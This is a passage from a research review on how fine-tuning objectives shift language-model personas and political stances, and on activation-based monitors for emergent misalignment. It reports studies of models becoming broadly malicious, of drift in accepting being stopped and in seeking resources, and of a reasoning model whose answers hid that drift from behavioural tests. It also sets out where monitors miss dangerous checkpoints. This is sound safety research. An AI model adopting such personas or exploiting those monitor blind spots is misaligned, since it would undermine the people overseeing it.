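The anchor might still work in combination with the preference term. In the printed loss, with the paper's weight of 0.05, training raises the log-probability of the chosen response with strength 1 + 0.05 · σ(−Δ) and lowers that of the rejected one with strength 0.05 · σ(−Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's. Since σ is always below 1, this is SFT plus a push against the rejected response that is at most a twentieth as strong. If the chosen response is already e⁵ (about 150) times as likely as the rejected one, the push falls to 0.0003. So small an addition is unlikely to have both removed the drift entirely and lowered maths accuracy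 by more than 13 points, so something else probably differed.

The training data may explain ORPO's stability. The rejected responses included unsafe ones, which gave ORPO and DPO information about safety that SFT never received. DPO still drifted, so unsafe examples alone were not enough to prevent drift. But ORPO could have remained stable because it learned to avoid unsafe responses while learning the task, which is closer to a small amount of safety training than to anchoring.

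ORPO may also have drifted less because it learned less. Every run had a fixed token budget. If the tokens of rejected responses counted towards it, ORPO would have trained on roughly half as many worked solutions as SFT. Comparing the persona scores of models with equal maths accuracy would help test this.

The DPO and KL results are also hard to interpret. The DPO run may have had no reference model, in which case its drift is weak evidence about standard DPO. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001 and should have given almost the same results as plain SFT, yet the penalised models had stable personas and smaller gains in capability. The code may have applied a stronger penalty than the paper reports. The study reports no reruns with different seeds, so the difference may also be due to chance.

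It is therefore unclear why two of the objectives did not cause the drift. The finding that SFT on correct maths solutions can raise Dark Triad scores is still useful, because nobody choosing a maths dataset would expect it. Projecting the activations of all six sets of models onto persona directions would show whether the ORPO and KL models' activations stayed in place or only their answers did.

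### Political stances under four algorithms

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked which side models take on questions such as immigration and abortion during training. They started with four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained all the weights, first with SFT and then with a preference algorithm. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions five times each, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues, they did not measure activations.

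SFT changed the stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. Training the 3B Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets' leanings, since 72% of WildChat's examples on the tested topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

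Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference algorithms. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a learned reward model and a KL penalty. SimPO trains for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Ordinary preference data rarely contrast opposing stances, so Bhatia and colleagues also built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer. In the built pairs, the supportive response was the chosen one.

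| Algorithm | Ordinary data, immigration | Ordinary data, climate change | Opposed pairs, immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.15 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on ordinary data changes stances little or not at all. Many of their results fit this conclusion, but SimPO shifted the stance on climate change by 0.27, which is more than the 0.15 shift they count as a real effect of SFT on Alpaca.

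The researchers attribute PPO's stability on the opposed pairs to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow more drift. But PPO also had a KL penalty when trained on ordinary data, and there it moved stances by up to 0.20. On the opposed pairs, the reward model may have provided only a weak training signal for changing stances.

DPO moved the model furthest on those pairs, even though its loss includes a reference model. SimPO, which has no reference model, moved it much less. When the opposing response was the chosen one, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because opposition was unlikely after SFT. Whether the loss has a reference model is therefore a poor guide to how stable a model's character will be.

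They found less drift with a smaller DPO coefficient β, whereas in the ideal solution derived earlier, a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference. Both can be true because the gradient of the DPO loss contains a factor of β. A larger β can therefore make the model move faster in a short training run, even though it keeps the final solution closer to the reference.

### Persona directions before and after safety training

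A pretrained model has directions for traits such as evil long before any safety training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona directions from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Because a pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex and had the model continue a story about him. The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Their cosine similarity with the directions at the end of pretraining was about 0.3, but they could still steer the finished chat model.

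To find the stage at which safety training suppresses a persona, the researchers added the same pretrained directions to the model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, and measured how much each direction raised the trait in the model's answers. They scaled the additions to the typical length of each model's activations to keep the comparison fair. The effect of the evil and sycophantic directions fell only after DPO. SFT weakened the effect of the impolite direction, and RLVR made little further difference.

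DPO came after SFT and used different data, including preferences against harmful answers. The drop may therefore reflect those examples rather than the DPO loss. That would also explain why DPO on maths appeared to raise Dark Triad scores. SFT seemed to strengthen the evil direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that such directions are easier to extract from an instruction-tuned model, but that cannot explain a rise in this test because every direction came from the pretrained model.

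A weaker steering effect is not the same as representation drift, because DPO could have either moved the activations away from evil or changed later layers so that the same steering affects the answer less. Suppression was weaker overall on a second model, Apertus-8B, although the early evil directions lost almost all their effect on its chat version.

### Return to the base model or growth of a persona

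If pretrained models contain an evil persona that safety training suppresses, harmful tuning could bring it back either by undoing the safety training in general, which would return the model towards its base version, or by strengthening the persona specifically. Drake and Eberstadt distinguished between these explanations in Qwen2.5-32B. They tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions on 6,000 examples of insecure code, with secure answers to the same requests as a control, using either rank-32 LoRA or full-parameter SFT.

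The analysis uses two directions in the later layers. The alignment direction runs from the base model's average activation to the instruction-tuned model's, so a negative cosine between a model's movement and this direction means a return towards the base. The persona direction runs from aligned answers to misaligned ones. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04. The table shows the cosine between each instruction-tuned model's movement and each direction.

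| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine with alignment direction | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | 3.4% | −0.75 to −0.80 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, secure code | about 0.1% | −0.75 to −0.80 | about 0 |
| Full SFT, insecure code | 0.3% | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.05 to −0.10 |
| Full SFT, secure code | about 0.2% | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.05 to −0.08 |

Movement back towards the base model made up a similar proportion of the total movement in all four models, but only the model with a positive persona component gave misaligned answers at a noticeable rate. Returning towards the base model was therefore not sufficient for emergent misalignment. The persona component was small, with a cosine of 0.11, and accounted for about 1% of the squared movement, compared with about 60% for the return to the base model.

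These results call for caution for two reasons. The persona direction came from LoRA models that were already misaligned, including the one in the first row, so the positive cosine in that row is partly a result of how the direction was derived. This does not affect the results for secure code and full SFT. Every run also used a plain-text prompt without the chat format. Training a chat model on plain text could push it towards its base version regardless of what the examples contain, which might explain why the return was so uniform.

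Interventions further supported the persona explanation. Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

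That medical model had undergone full SFT, so full SFT does not always prevent emergent misalignment. It did so for insecure code, where nothing in the examples openly signals harm. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full SFT has enough capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, whereas low-rank LoRA relies on an existing persona.

The persona's direction also depended on the training data. Directions extracted after training on code or on medical, financial or sports advice had pairwise cosines of 0.03 to 0.27, after a rescaling that stops a few large coordinates from dominating. Repeating the code training with different seeds gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so the differences between subjects are mostly not due to random variation between runs. Removing the code direction from the medical model did not reduce its misalignment. A monitor that tracks one persona direction could easily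 miss a harmful change caused by other data.

### Monitoring seven traits

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven directions at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. Before fine-tuning, they extracted the directions from four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. During LoRA training, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint, averaged the activations at the last prompt token, and projected the change onto each direction, which gave seven numbers per checkpoint.

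For each language model, the researchers fitted a separate regression on four datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers from those numbers. They tested the regressions on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 were. The table compares the seven traits with simpler measures.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
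|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear model | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The evil direction, extracted as in *Persona Vectors*, caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but raised many false alarms. Total distance, which measures how far the activations had moved, raised fewer false alarms but missed more dangerous checkpoints. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the alarm threshold, was slightly higher, so tracking the evil direction was no better overall.

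The seven traits did much better, but only with a flexible model such as a random forest, which can learn different rules for different ranges of the inputs. With a linear model, they did worse than distance. The choice of traits also mattered, since the same random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when given seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when given seven random directions.

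In the Llama and Gemma models, training on harmless maths and training on bad medical advice moved the seven-trait profile in almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.98 to a shared main axis. The movements differed mainly in size, but Nghiem and colleagues chose a learning rate for each combination of model and dataset, so some of that difference may come from the learning rate rather than the content. The movements could also still differ in direction, because at a cosine of 0.98 about a fifth of a movement's length is at right angles to the axis. Two Llama runs moved the profile equally far along the axis, but one of the resulting models gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%.

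In a matched experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on the same 1,000 questions about extreme sports, with dangerous answers in one run and safe answers in another, using the same training recipe. Safe training moved the Llama profile 72% as far as dangerous training did, and the Qwen profile 65% as far. Yet misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% after safe training and reached 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

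The monitor gives little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm in four before misaligned answers passed 6%, in 16 at the same checkpoint, and in four afterwards. Its accuracy also depends on the data used to calibrate it. A random forest fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14B Qwen model, and recalibrating on that model's own data reduced the misses to 16.4%. In full-parameter runs, most of the movement in activations happened within ten steps, and a monitor fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.

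### When reasoning hides the change

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran this trait monitor alongside a behavioural test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned both models on medical advice and varied the share of harmful advice from 0% to 100%. The behavioural test covered harmful requests, acceptance of being stopped or modified, and willingness to take more resources or access than a task needs.

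In Llama, the answers and the activations changed together as the share of harmful advice in the training data rose. In Qwen, the activations moved just as steadily, but the answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and they changed noticeably only at 90%. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning and asked the same Qwen model again, its answers shifted steadily with the harmful share, closely matching the activations.

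The polite answers did not seem to hide bad intentions, because the reasoning text was about as well aligned as the answers. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning hid about half as much of the change as the reasoning did, though Kaplan considers this estimate less certain. Part of the effect may therefore come from having any text between the question and the answer.

This is the clearest case so far in which measuring activations revealed a change that an ordinary behavioural test missed. The evidence comes from one reasoning model fine-tuned on deliberately harmful data, so other models may behave differently. But a company that tests a tuned model with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save money, could release a model with a persona that its tests didn't detect.

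### Distance and direction

A model's movement along a persona direction equals the total distance it moved multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its movement and that direction. This explains much of the apparent disagreement about whether distance or direction matters more. Nghiem and colleagues used the same LoRA set-up throughout, and in Llama and Gemma most runs moved in nearly the same direction. The cosine was therefore almost fixed, and distance was a good guide to persona. Drake and Eberstadt compared training methods that moved models in different directions, so distance was misleading.

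| Training on insecure code | Distance moved | Cosine with persona direction | Movement along persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 88 | +0.17 | +15 | 10.4% |
| Full SFT | 154 | −0.10 | −16 | 0.3% |

Full SFT moved the activations 1.75 times as far and produced almost no broad misalignment. Different objectives, such as SFT and ORPO, probably also move activations in different directions, so total distance would be a poor way to rank them by how much they change the model's persona.

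Penalties on weight change may raise a similar problem. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared broad misalignment with misalignment confined to the subject of the training data. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they found the broad solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. If efficiency means fitting the training data with a smaller weight change, a penalty on weight change would favour broad misalignment. For example, if a model could fit a set of bad medical advice either by moving its weights 2 units and becoming generally malicious, or by moving them 5 units and giving bad advice only about medicine, the penalty would favour the generally malicious model.

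Zhang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule to look for narrower solutions. They found no schedule that gave clearly better behaviour outside finance at an equal or lower training loss. The schedules may all have led to the same solution. More capacity might not have helped either, since in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments 13.9% of answers were still misaligned after full SFT on risky financial advice.

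Drake and Eberstadt also tested a direct penalty on weight change during full SFT on insecure code. As they strengthened the penalty, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, so it did restrain learning. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose only from 1 in 800 to 9 in 800. Limiting the size of the weight change more tightly therefore did little to make the model adopt the misaligned persona, at least with this dataset and one run per setting. LoRA rank had a much larger effect, with misaligned answers falling from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.
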